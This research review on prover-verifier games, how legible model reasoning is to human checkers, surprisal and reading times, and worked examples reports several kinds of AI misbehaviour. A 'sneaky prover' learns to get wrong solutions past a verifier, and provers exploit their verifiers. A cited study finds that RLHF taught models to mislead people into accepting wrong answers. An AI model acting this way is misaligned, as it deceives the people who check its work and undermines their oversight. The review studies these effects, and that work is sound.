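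In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models on primary-school problems, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate worked solutions. They tested how easy the resulting text was to follow by having other models guess the answer from part of the reasoning. Two of the models began with almost no ability to solve the problems, and rewarding correct answers made their text harder to follow than imitation did. The third could already solve about 60 per cent of the problems, and its text was nearly equally easy to follow under both methods. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems, but not when training only sharpens a skill it already has. That conclusion doesn't fit Kirchner and colleagues' result, because their starting model was already fairly good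 at such problems and its text still became harder to read under correctness training.

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for its verifier score, they found no significant change in how accurately people judged its solutions over three rounds. This result comes from an earlier pilot, which they call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have created a trend or hidden one. The researchers also ended each round only once the prover's accuracy had dropped below 20 per cent, and they showed people solutions from the end of the round. By then the prover had learned to exploit the verifier, so the result is weak evidence against a verifier that still works.

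### Wrong solutions that fool people too

The pilot also included solutions from the sneaky prover, which tries to get wrong answers past the verifier. The ten contractors judged a fairly high share of these correctly, but the share fell over the rounds, even though the sneaky prover learned only from the small verifier's scores and never from human feedback. This suggests that some of the same things are difficult for a small model and a hurried person. Fatigue could also have caused the fall, since people saw the later rounds last, although practice should have made them more accurate.

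The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the solutions piece by piece. The worst piece of a wrong solution stayed very bad throughout, but the average piece improved, so later wrong solutions were mostly sound apart from a local flaw. In one from round 3, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of wall, and each $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to 4 gallons, and puts each flatmate's share at $100. The correct result is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and owe $75 each. The other steps are sound, and a reader without a calculator could easily miss the division error.

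Another round 3 solution with a high verifier score has cruder errors. In the problem, Bart burns 5 logs a day from the start of November to the end of February. The solution counts 11 days in November, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14, and arrives at 70 logs for the whole winter. Most adults would catch that quickly, so only some of the errors that fool the verifier would also fool a person.

Readers can't assume that clear text is correct, because the prover-verifier game trains one model to write both correct and wrong solutions clearly. Models can also learn to mislead people without being told to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied ordinary training on human feedback and gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each output. After training, the models were no better at the tasks but more convincing. The rate at which people accepted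 wrong outputs rose by 24.1 per cent on questions about long texts and by 18.3 per cent on programming problems. Human readers don't get the practice that the verifier in the prover-verifier game gets from training on persuasive wrong solutions.

### What the deadline can reveal about load

Cognitive load theory would predict much of what the contractors did. Without scratch paper, they had to remember intermediate results or find them again on the screen. Text that makes this harder adds extraneous load and leaves less working memory for checking, so verdicts should become slower and less accurate. But verdicts would also become slower and less accurate if the text were too long for 45 seconds or left out a step the reader needed.

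The timings are also hard to interpret because Kirchner and colleagues averaged only the time people took to reach a correct verdict. If most readers misjudge a solution, its difficulty shows up mainly in the error rate, and the average time comes from the few who judged it correctly, some of them by guessing. A fast correct verdict may mean that the text was easy, or that the reader skimmed it and guessed right.

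The researchers did not ask for effort ratings, use NASA-TLX or set a second task. Readers can judge two texts equally quickly and accurately even if one is more tiring to read, so the helpful prover's text could take more effort than the starting model's without these results showing it.

The study provides even less evidence about learning. The contractors never had to solve a related problem afterwards, and the researchers capped their hours partly to keep learning from distorting the results. The contractors presumably knew primary-school arithmetic already, whereas the layouts that cognitive load research recommends are mostly for people who don't yet know how to solve the problem.

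### Studies with people since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the human study in 2025 or 2026. Kim and Lee reran the game with other models but without human readers, and Sivakumaran and colleagues used a model to grade legibility. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, still lists a human study as future work. That study would record which checks people made and why they stopped, and would count wrong claims accepted separately from true claims rejected. Kirchner and colleagues' accuracy measure combines these two errors, although accepting a wrong solution is usually more dangerous.

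In several newer studies, people assess model-written reasoning, but the studies don't test the game. *R2IF* (2026) trained a small model to call software functions, rewarding both its reasoning and its decisions. Eight evaluators rated its text 4.8 for comprehensibility, against 3.2 for the untrained model and 2.7 after training with a simple right-or-wrong reward. That fits the finding that rewarding correctness alone makes text worse for people, but ratings from eight people are weak evidence, and the evaluators did not have to find errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which everyday users judge AI answers to maths problems, some with an explanation and some without. Kirchner and colleagues had no answer-only condition, so their results can't show how much having a written solution helps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive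 Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people check solutions to primary-school problems in standard and interactive formats, which tests how solutions are displayed rather than how the model is trained.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) comes closest to measuring cognitive load. Each participant saw one kind of reasoning trace and rated it for interpretability and for mental demand, effort and frustration. Traces that an algorithm had generated to be correct were rated the most interpretable, followed by summaries and after-the-fact explanations of traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and then the raw traces. Nobody has asked readers of text from a prover-verifier game the same questions.

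Clarity ratings can mislead, because people can find a text clear and still misunderstand it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read a model's reasoning and tried to say which steps had influenced which. They were right 29 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, and none reached 50 per cent. The correct answers depended on how the model had behaved, not on the logic of the text, so people might still do well at checking the argument itself.

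## Is what is easy for a small model also easy for a person?

A small verifier is a useful stand-in for a human reader if it ranks solutions roughly as people would, even if it doesn't work like a human mind. But if some solutions are easy for the verifier for reasons that don't apply to people, training against it will produce text that is easier only for models.

### Where a small model and a person struggle

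A small model may be a useful stand-in for a human reader because it probably fails where a beginner does, when a solution skips steps or requires a long chain of inference. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it processes, and a small model does less than a large one. The verifier in the prover-verifier game also gives its score without writing out any working. If the pencil solution jumped straight to "34 pencils left over", the verifier would have to do two multiplications and a subtraction internally, and a small one would often get them wrong. If the solution includes 144 and 110, the verifier has to check only one operation per line. This helps a person without scratch paper in much the same way, because they would otherwise have to remember 144 while working out 110.

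Kirchner and colleagues' pilot offers a little support for the idea that what is easy for a small model is also easy for a person, since the prover that learned to fool a small verifier also fooled more people over time. Transfer utility tests more directly whether a text leaves gaps, but the reader in that test is also a model.

Text that is easy for a small model may be hard for a person, partly because people forget what they read earlier. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that most language models have direct access to every earlier word in a text, across tens of thousands of words or more, and that this access doesn't fade with time. In one of their examples, a model predicts the second mention of "onions" thousands of words after the first. A solution that defines P at the start and uses it three pages later would therefore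 be very easy for a verifier to follow and quite hard for a person. The verifier also doesn't get tired or face a deadline like the one Kirchner and colleagues set their contractors.

Models and people also have different background knowledge. According to Oh and Linzen, an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while the Llama 3 models were trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Even a small model may therefore not need an explanation of a technical term that a beginner has never seen. On other subjects, the beginner knows more. The prover trained against Kirchner and colleagues' smallest verifier wrote a solution that turned people's ages into dollars, an error that a twelve-year-old would notice.

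So a small model and a person should disagree on some texts. Long solutions with distant cross-references and unexplained terms should be easier for the model, and solutions with crude slips in arithmetic or common sense should be easier for the person to reject. Almost nobody has used worked solutions to study how often such texts come up, or whether the two agree on the rest. But psychologists of language have compared models with human readers for years, using ordinary prose.

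### Surprisal

Their main tool is surprisal, which is a measure of how unexpected a word is. A language model reads the text up to a certain point and gives every possible next word a probability. The surprisal of the word that actually comes next is minus the logarithm of its probability:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

A word to which the model assigns a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 1/8 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0. According to surprisal theory, the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal, so a 6-bit word should take twice as much effort to read as a 3-bit word.

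One of the training methods already penalizes something close to surprisal. Cetin and colleagues reduce a teacher model's reward when a student model assigns low probability to the steps of an explanation. If a small model's surprisal tracked human effort, that penalty would also make text easier for people.

Low surprisal does not mean that a statement is correct. Suppose a model that can subtract gives "34" a probability of 1/2 after "144 − 110 =" and gives "44" a probability of 1/64. The right answer then has a surprisal of 1 bit and the wrong one has 6 bits. A tired reader may read either answer without pausing. A model that can't subtract may give the two numbers about the same probability, and its surprisal would then not reveal the error.

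### Larger models fit human readers worse

To test surprisal theory, researchers record how long people spend on each word of a text. They first predict those times from simple properties such as word length, then add a model's surprisal and see how much the prediction improves. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting reading times.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite with newer models. They tested how well surprisal from 17 models in three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters, fit two sets of reading times. One set came from 181 people who read stories one word at a time by pressing a key, and the other from an eye-tracking study of 10 people who read newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets,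 the smallest model fit best, and the fit got steadily worse as the models grew.

This result is less encouraging for small verifiers than it looks, because the models that fitted people best had only around 125 million parameters. The largest GPT-2 model has about 1.5 billion, the same as Kim and Lee's verifier, and it fitted people worse than the three smaller versions did. In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024) tested 30 models on a different set of readers, and the best had only 70 million parameters. Many of the models that researchers now call small are therefore already large enough to fit people worse than smaller ones do.

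A model can also be too weak. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) varied model size and training data separately. Most models best predicted human reading times after training on about two billion words and word fragments, which is tiny by current standards, and their predictions got worse with more training. But models without enough capacity never reached a good fit. This loosely resembles the workable range of verifier sizes that Kirchner and colleagues found, although they measured something else and the numbers don't carry over.

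### Why the fit gets worse

Oh and Schuler traced much of the problem to names, other nouns and adjectives. These words were much more predictable to larger models than to people, so the models' predicted reading times were too short. Average surprisal on these words was typically over 2 bits lower for the largest models than for the smallest, which means that the largest gave them about four times the probability or more. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) confirmed that the trend is strongest for the rarest words, which large models learn to predict too well.

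Oh and Linzen explain this partly by what models remember from training. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers never knew that or have forgotten it. They attribute the rest to the model's exact memory of the text it is given. People struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" because they lose track of which animal ate the malt. Models predict much less difficulty with this sentence than people have.

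Experiments with repeated text fit the memory explanation. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, asked people to guess upcoming words in passages that repeated themselves. People's guesses closely matched GPT-2's the first time through, but soon diverged once memory could help. When the researchers altered part of the model so that it favoured recent words, its predictions became much more like people's. This matters for worked solutions, which constantly reuse their own results. A model can easily copy the 144 in the third line of the pencil solution.

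Other findings are harder to reconcile with that account. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) describes models that forget earlier words roughly as people do. These models learned language better but predicted reading times worse, mainly for rare words. The memory explanation implies that they would underestimate the reading times of those words, but they did not. Several earlier studies that Oh and Linzen cite found that limiting a model's access to earlier words improved its fit to reading times, so the evidence on forgetting is mixed.

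In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) suggest a simpler explanation, that reading times mostly follow simple statistics such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. In data from 470 readers, these two statistics correlated with reading times better than counts based on longer sequences did. Language models learn such patterns early in training and subtler ones later. Their surprisal matched human reading times best at about the point in training when their predictions most resembled the simple counts. Oh and Linzen consider models based on such counts too limited to explain human prediction, so the disagreement is still open.

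The inner layers of large models may also be more human-like than their output. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) examined the predictions a model would make if it stopped partway through its layers. Surprisal from these inner layers fitted human data at least as well as surprisal from small models. But using this would require choosing a layer, and the right choice depends on the reader. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, studied people reading English as a second language. In 10 of the 12 models they tested, deeper layers tended to matter more for readers with small vocabularies when predicting the time first spent on a word. The difference was slight, and choosing the best layer improved predictions for new texts only a little.

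How well a model's difficulty matches a reader's also depends on knowledge of the subject. Škrjanec and Demberg (2026), in *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*, used eye-tracking data from German biology and physics students who read textbook passages from both fields. Models adapted to a student's own field through extra training predicted some of that student's reading times better than models chosen for their accuracy on the text. Oh and Linzen add that too much of this training made the fit worse, presumably because the model had then learned more about the field than the student had.

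Small models seem to fit human reading times because they know fewer facts and make cruder guesses about the next word. None of these explanations depends on small models reasoning as people do. The similarity is real, but it provides very little evidence about whether a small verifier and a human beginner get stuck at the same missing step.

### What reading times can show about reasoning

The choice of reading-time measure also matters. First-pass time is how long the eyes stay on a word before they leave it for the first time. Go-past time runs until the eyes move on to later text, so it includes any rereading of earlier words. Total time is all the time spent looking at the word.

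Michaelov and Levy explain why first-pass time reveals little about reasoning. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and need over 100 of those to prepare the next eye movement. By their estimate, a reader starts preparing to leave a typical word no more than 450 milliseconds after first looking at the word before it. At that point the brain is still retrieving the earlier word's meaning and has not yet fitted it into the sentence, let alone done arithmetic such as subtracting 110 from 144.

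Go-past and total time are more promising. A reader who reaches 144 in the third line of the pencil solution and glances back to see where it came from will have a longer go-past time there. Škrjanec and Demberg found their improvement in these later measures. But a glance back could mean that the reader forgot the number, doubted it or lost their place. Michaelov and Levy note that researchers don't yet know what causes readers to look back.

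People who check a solution also read differently from people who read a story, because they have a question in mind and often reread lines. Gruteke Klein and colleagues studied both situations with 360 readers. Half saw a question before each paragraph, and everyone read two of the articles twice. Readers still slowed down for surprising words, but surprisal predicted their reading times less well than in ordinary first reading. Giving the model the question didn't improve the predictions. When the researchers also gave it the earlier copy of the paragraph, which the rereaders had seen, surprisal fell almost to zero and no longer predicted reading times, because the model, unlike the readers, had effectively memorised the paragraph.

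Solving times are a better guide to the load from reasoning itself. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* reports that, in four kinds of reasoning task, models produce longer reasoning traces on the problems that take people longer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) made a similar comparison for problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Longer problems also take longer to read, but a clear match remained for at least one model after the researchers removed the effect of length. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the match stayed the same when two related models reasoned with more or less effort. It also lists several published exchanges with critics about what the match means.

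Even if we accept these results, they are about how hard a problem is, which is mostly intrinsic load and so beyond a prover's control. A model could agree perfectly with people about which problems are hard and still disagree with them about which of two solutions to the same problem is easier to follow.

### When training data is hard to read

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* comes closer to comparing different texts for the same problems. Siddhant Bhambri and two colleagues at Arizona State University used questions about people's careers, each with a list of dated facts. A typical question asks which other employer somebody had while working for a certain company. They compared four kinds of trace: DeepSeek R1's original reasoning, another model's summaries of that reasoning, the same model's explanations of it, and correct traces generated by an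 algorithm, which state how the events relate in time and quote the facts that determine the answer.

The formats differ greatly in length. In one example, the correct trace has about 50 words. The R1 trace has about 270, including a pass through every employer on the list and then a discussion of whether to give one name or two.

The researchers trained four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of trace. Three of the four answered new questions best after training on the R1 traces, while the correct traces were among the worst for training. Separate groups of 25 people then read five examples of one kind and filled in three questions from NASA-TLX, on a scale from 1 to 5 where a higher number means more load:

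| Trace | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.65 | 4.54 | 4.58 |
| Summary of R1 | 2.87 | 2.39 | 2.04 |
| Explanation of R1 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 2.42 |
| Correct, from an algorithm | 2.31 | 2.86 | 2.42 |

People found the R1 traces by far the hardest. None of the other three kinds was easiest on every measure. The correct traces had the lowest mental demand, but people reported more effort with them than with the summaries or explanations, and the summaries were the least frustrating. The researchers' main hypothesis test covers only the R1 and correct traces. In an appendix, they also compare the R1 traces with the summaries and explanations, and find reliable differences in effort and frustration but not in mental demand. They did not test for differences among the three easier kinds.

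The paper calls these figures medians, but 25 whole-number ratings can't have a median of 4.65, so they are presumably averages. Even as averages, they fit poorly with the paper's statistical tests. For mental demand, the test statistic for R1 against the explanations implies that a random reader of R1 traces gave a higher rating than a random reader of the explanations about 58 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Averages of 4.65 and 2.92 would require that share to be at least two-thirds. The broad result probably holds, because the gaps are large and all point the same way for R1, but the exact numbers may be wrong.

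What does this mean for small verifiers? Less than it seems to, because training on a text is different from checking it. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this directly by training models on deliberately wrong traces with the right answers attached. On the career questions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 63.9 per cent after training on wrong traces and 52.9 per cent after training on correct ones. On a set of questions from a search engine, the correct traces did better, at 26.3 against 20.3 per cent. If a model can gain from traces that make no sense, its gains are no evidence that it could follow them. (The human ratings in that paper are identical to those in the table, so the two papers count as one study of readers.)

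The results are therefore a warning for distillation, where the text a small model learns from best may be hard for people to read. They do not show whether a small model would also have found the R1 traces hard to check, because the experiments did not test whether the models could judge if a trace was right or whether people could find errors.

### A large trial of simplified text

There is much better evidence on whether people benefit from text that models have rewritten and graded. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google in which several versions of Gemini worked in a loop. One rewrote short texts in simpler language. A second graded the rewrites for readability, and a third broke the original into claims and checked whether the rewrite kept each one. Another model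 then used the scores to improve the rewriter's instructions. The researchers stopped the loop after 824 rounds, when the scores had levelled off.

They then recruited 4,563 people and gave each person texts from one of six subject areas, leaving out anyone with a background in that area. The 31 texts covered topics such as medicine, law and personal finance. The researchers randomly assigned people to read the original, the simplified version or both. After each text, people answered two multiple-choice questions with five options each. Half the groups could look back at the text while they answered.

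Among people who could look back at the text, those with the original got 44.3 per cent of the questions right and those with the simplified version got 48.2 per cent, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical papers and much smaller for other texts. People who couldn't look back did worse overall, but the simplified text helped them about as much.

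People also rated the task 0.33 points easier (0.28 to 0.38) on a five-point scale when they read the simplified text, and they were 0.24 points more confident in their answers. Readers became more confident even about the texts on biology and on literature and philosophy, although Guidroz and colleagues don't list either subject among those where accuracy clearly improved. The researchers conclude that confidence is a poor substitute for a test of comprehension.

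Text that scores well with model graders can help people, at least a little. But the trial doesn't support using small models as graders. The model that graded readability was larger than the one that wrote the text, whereas in a prover-verifier game the verifier is smaller. The researchers also improved the grader's instructions with human ratings of 129 pairs of texts. This gave it some guidance on what people find readable, which Kirchner and colleagues' verifier didn't have. The largest gains came where the rewriter explained technical terms, for example by adding that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs. That addition wouldn't make the text easier to check for a verifier that had learned the term in training.

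Guidroz and colleagues acknowledge that paid survey takers have an incentive to answer quickly, and that more motivated readers might gain more or less. The questions tested whether people understood a passage just after reading it. They didn't test whether people could spot an error in the passage or apply what they had read to a new problem.

### Do effort ratings measure load?

The trial measured cognitive load with a single question about how easy or difficult people had found it to answer the two comprehension questions. Guidroz and colleagues call this a simplified NASA-TLX, but it measures the difficulty of the questions as much as that of the text. Someone who understood little and guessed quickly may truthfully say that answering was easy. The ratings of reasoning traces have a different weakness. People gave one rating after five examples, and the R1 traces were several times longer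 than the correct ones, so a rating of 4.65 could mean that people had to hold too much in mind or that they were tired of reading.

Educational psychologists have long argued about such ratings. Ton de Jong set out many of the objections in a 2010 review of cognitive load theory. Researchers used different scales and wordings and collected ratings at different moments, and no scale had an agreed point at which load became overload. He also doubted that researchers could tell the types of load apart. A single rating gives only a total, and researchers often decided which type had changed only after seeing whether people had learned more, so they could explain almost any result.

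Supporters of the theory have responded by redefining germane load, which leaves only two types to separate, and by writing longer questionnaires. In 2013, Jimmie Leppink and colleagues published one with ten items, some about how complex the topic was and others about how unclear the explanations were. Answers to the two sets of items formed separate groups, as the theory predicts. That is progress, but the questionnaire depends on people knowing why they are struggling. A pupil who is shaky on subtraction may well blame the explanation when they get stuck at 144 − 110.

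Experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty by giving randomly chosen groups of similar readers the same problem with different solutions. The problem's own complexity is then the same for both groups, so a difference in their ratings must come from the solutions, and readers don't have to say which type of load they felt. The solutions should be about equally long and contain the same steps, or the comparison will mix up layout with the amount of text. The study of reasoning traces kept the problems fixed but not the length, and Guidroz and colleagues' rewriter added definitions as well as simplifying the wording.

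Even a well-matched experiment needs a measure of performance beside the ratings, because a reader who stops trying also reports little effort.

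## Is a solution that is easy to check also a good worked example?

A worked example is a problem shown with its full step-by-step solution to study. The helpful prover's solutions and the four-step solution to the pencil problem both have this form. Beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from spending the same time solving problems, which psychologists call the worked-example effect. If solutions written for a small verifier have the same effect, they could help people learn as well as check answers. But a good example also has to prepare the reader to solve the next problem, and the prover-verifier game doesn't reward solutions for that.

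### Why studying can beat solving

Suppose a pupil who is new to algebra has to rearrange $b(a+c)=d$ so that $a$ stands alone. They compare the equation with the goal, try a move that might bring the two closer, and repeat. Psychologists call this means-ends analysis. The pupil has to keep the equation, the goal, the possible moves and the failed attempts in mind at once. Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2022) explain in *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* that beginners search slowly and unsystematically, and that the search uses up working memory they need for learning. They may well reach the answer without noticing which moves led to it.

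A pupil who studies the solution doesn't have to search:

$$a+c=\frac{d}{b}, \qquad a=\frac{d}{b}-c$$

Pupils who study a worked example don't have to search for the solution, so they can use the spare working memory to look for a pattern, for example that they should undo the multiplication outside the bracket before the addition inside it. Cognitive load theory counts the search for a solution as extraneous load, because the pupil needs to learn a method, not the answer to this particular equation.

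In five experiments published in 1985 as *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared two ways of practising algebra. Some students solved problems in the usual way. Others worked through pairs of similar problems, studying the solution to the first and solving the second. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, both groups practised for the same amount of time, but the students who had studied examples later solved similar problems in about half the time and made about a fifth as many errors. They had no advantage on problems that differed even modestly from the examples.

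So the students had learned something useful but narrow. A pupil who has studied the solution above can probably rearrange $p(q+r)=s$, but may get stuck on $(a+c)/b=d$, where the first step is to multiply.

### How large and how reliable is the effect?

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies, covering primary school to university. On average, worked examples raised mathematics scores by 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied examples did better than about 68 per cent of the comparison group.

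The results vary widely around that average. An earlier version of the same team's analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), found an average of 0.43 across 185 results, which ranged from −1.80 to 4.66. In 41 of them, the students with worked examples did worse. The researchers attributed about 94 per cent of the variation to real differences between studies and the rest to chance.

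Most of this research compares studying an example with not studying one, so it provides little evidence about which wording of a solution teaches best. A checkable solution would probably bring some of the average benefit of studying an example because it is complete and usually correct. It is harder to tell whether the features that make it checkable also make it a better example.

### Labels for groups of steps

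The psychologist Richard Catrambone studied worked examples that mark which steps serve a common purpose. In the pencil problem, a teacher could write "Find what is left over" above the first three steps and "Share it out" above the last. A pupil who then gets a problem about packing bottles into crates when some are broken would know to find what is left over first, even if that takes different sums. Psychologists call these intermediate aims subgoals.

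*Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reviews this research. In the first experiment, by Catrambone and Keith Holyoak, college students studied four examples about the Poisson distribution, a formula for how often rare events happen. Half the students had notes that pointed out the subgoals. On a test with two familiar and four new types of problem, the students with notes did better on one of the new problems, and the two groups did about equally well on the rest. Catrambone found the advantage more consistently in later studies.

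Catrambone also found that a label's wording mattered less than its presence. Putting each group of steps on a separate line, without a label, worked just as well. He proposes that the grouping prompts students to ask themselves why those steps belong together, and that the answer helps them with new problems.

A verifier probably wouldn't reward blank lines or headings, because neither affects whether 144 − 110 is 34. A prover might still learn to use headings if the verifier happened to associate them with correct solutions, but it could just as easily learn to put them in the wrong places.

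### Prompts and missing steps

In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues reported that successful students spent longer on worked examples than others and explained the steps to themselves more actively. Psychologists call this self-explanation. The finding doesn't establish that self-explanation caused their success, because students who understand more may simply have more to explain. Many teachers still add questions such as "Why do we subtract here?", because most students don't explain much unless asked.

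The evidence for self-explanation prompts is mixed. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples with these prompts had smaller benefits than those without. Their analysis compares different experiments, which may also have differed in difficulty or in the time students had, so it doesn't prove that the prompts did harm. It does show that adding them doesn't guarantee better learning.

A prompt that asks the student a question should not raise the verifier's score, because an unanswered question is not evidence that the solution is correct. A prover could earn a higher score by answering the question itself, but then the student would have less to explain.

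Teachers also leave steps out on purpose, a method known as fading. The student first sees a complete example, then one without its last step, then one with two steps missing, until they are solving the whole problem. In experiments, fading reliably helped students solve problems like those they had studied, but not very different ones. Atkinson and Alexander Renkl, with M. M. Merrill, therefore combined fading with prompts to name the principle behind each step. In two experiments published in 2003, this improved results on both kinds of problem without taking extra time.

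The aims of the checker and the teacher conflict over missing steps. Small verifiers struggle with them, so training is likely to push the prover to fill in the gaps that a teacher might leave. Ben's copy of the pencil solution had a blank step, which led him to a wrong verdict but prepared him for the next problem. How many steps a teacher should leave out depends on what the student already knows.

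### More than one example

Some of the benefit of worked examples comes from seeing more than one. Stephen Reed and Cheryl Bolstad taught college students to solve problems about people who work at different rates. Students who saw one simple and one complex example did better than those who saw only one example, even when that example came with a list of general instructions.

The stories in the examples also matter. Jill Quilici and Richard Mayer taught students to choose the right statistical test for a problem. In one group's examples, each test always came with a similar story. In the other group's, each test came with several different stories, and the same stories appeared with different tests. The second group later picked the right test more often, presumably because they had learned that the story didn't indicate which test to use.

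Atkinson and colleagues recommend several examples of each type of problem, with practice problems close by. A verifier scores each solution separately, so its scores don't measure how well the examples work together.

### Why this step and not another?

Take an old puzzle about a farm with chickens and rabbits. The animals have 35 heads and 94 legs between them. How many of each are there? Here is one solution:

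> There are 23 chickens and 12 rabbits. That makes 23 + 12 = 35 heads, and 23 × 2 + 12 × 4 = 46 + 48 = 94 legs.

It is correct and very easy to check, but it doesn't help at all with a farm that has 50 heads and 136 legs. A pupil who has read it knows how to test a guess but not how to find the answer. Here is another solution:

1. If all 35 animals were chickens, they would have 35 × 2 = 70 legs.
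2. There are 94 − 70 = 24 legs more than that.
3. A rabbit has 2 more legs than a chicken, so there are 24 ÷ 2 = 12 rabbits, and 35 − 12 = 23 chickens.

This solution takes longer to check, because the reader has to accept a plainly false assumption and see why the answer is still correct. But the method works for any number of heads and legs. If all 50 animals on the other farm were chickens, they would have 100 legs, so the 36 extra legs, two per rabbit, mean there are 18 rabbits.

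Even this solution leaves out the reason for starting with the assumption that there are no rabbits. It does give the reason for dividing by 2, which is that a rabbit has 2 more legs than a chicken. The assumption helps because the puzzle has two unknown numbers, and pretending there are no rabbits leaves only the extra legs to explain. Someone who knows this can use the same trick on a problem about coins or tickets.

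Checking a solution requires establishing that each step is valid, but learning from it also requires understanding why the solver chose that step. A verifier's score can reward explanations that show a step is valid. For example, it would have been harder for the sneaky prover to multiply Aliya's age by 5 if it had also had to write "Shawna is three times as old as Aliya". But the reason for choosing a step usually has no bearing on whether the answer is right, so a verifier that predicts correctness can ignore it.

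Kirchner and colleagues' trained prover probably wouldn't write the first solution, because it has to find the answer in the same text that the verifier reads, and that usually means writing out some method. Kim and Lee's translator gets the answer in advance, so for a puzzle like this one, it could satisfy its verifier by stating the two numbers and checking them. Cetin and colleagues' teacher model also gets the solution in advance, but it would probably lose reward for suddenly producing 23 and 12, because its student model would assign those numbers a low probability at that point.

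### The Jacobian conjecture

A mathematical result from July 2026 shows the difference between checking and understanding even more clearly. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He announced it in a short post on X, from which Monash Lens took its headline, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*.

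The conjecture is about functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Such a function is locally invertible if points that are close enough together never end up in the same place. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether this is so, and for these functions it is so everywhere exactly when the determinant is a constant other than zero. According to the conjecture, no two points at all can then end up in the same place, however far apart they start. The counterexample takes three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$. With $u=1+xy$, it is

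$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix} u^3z+y^2u(4+3xy)\\ y+3xu^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Anyone who can work with fractions can check half of the counterexample, which is that the points $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ and $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ both end up at $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. For the second point, the bottom line gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The other half is that the Jacobian determinant is always −2, which someone who knows calculus can confirm with a brief calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated 20 July, the day of the announcement, verifies the whole counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle. Others had verified it with a second checker, Lean, by the end of that day.

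In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called this an extremely quick verification but wrote that the formula looked like a massive miracle. In a function of this size, the determinant could have had about 1,300 other terms, and all of them cancel. A reader can confirm the cancellation without understanding why it happens or how to find another such function.

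Tao then wrote a long explanation that split the task into three aims. The function had to be locally invertible, it had to send some distant points to the same place, and its inputs had to amount to ordinary three-dimensional space. He noted that he could work towards each aim separately, which is much like what Catrambone's labels do for students.

He started with a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial (such as $x+2$) by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Collisions occur because most cubics are the product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can be the linear polynomial, and the other two make up the quadratic, so three different starting points lead to the same cubic.

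To make the function locally invertible, Tao allowed only pairs of polynomials with no root in common (no value at which both are zero), and fixed their scale. A small change moves the roots only a little, so we can still tell which one belongs to the linear polynomial. He then restricted the function to a three-dimensional slice. For the right kind of slice, the inputs are equivalent to ordinary space. Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this equivalence and confirmed it by calculation. After a trivial change of variables, the result is the formula above.

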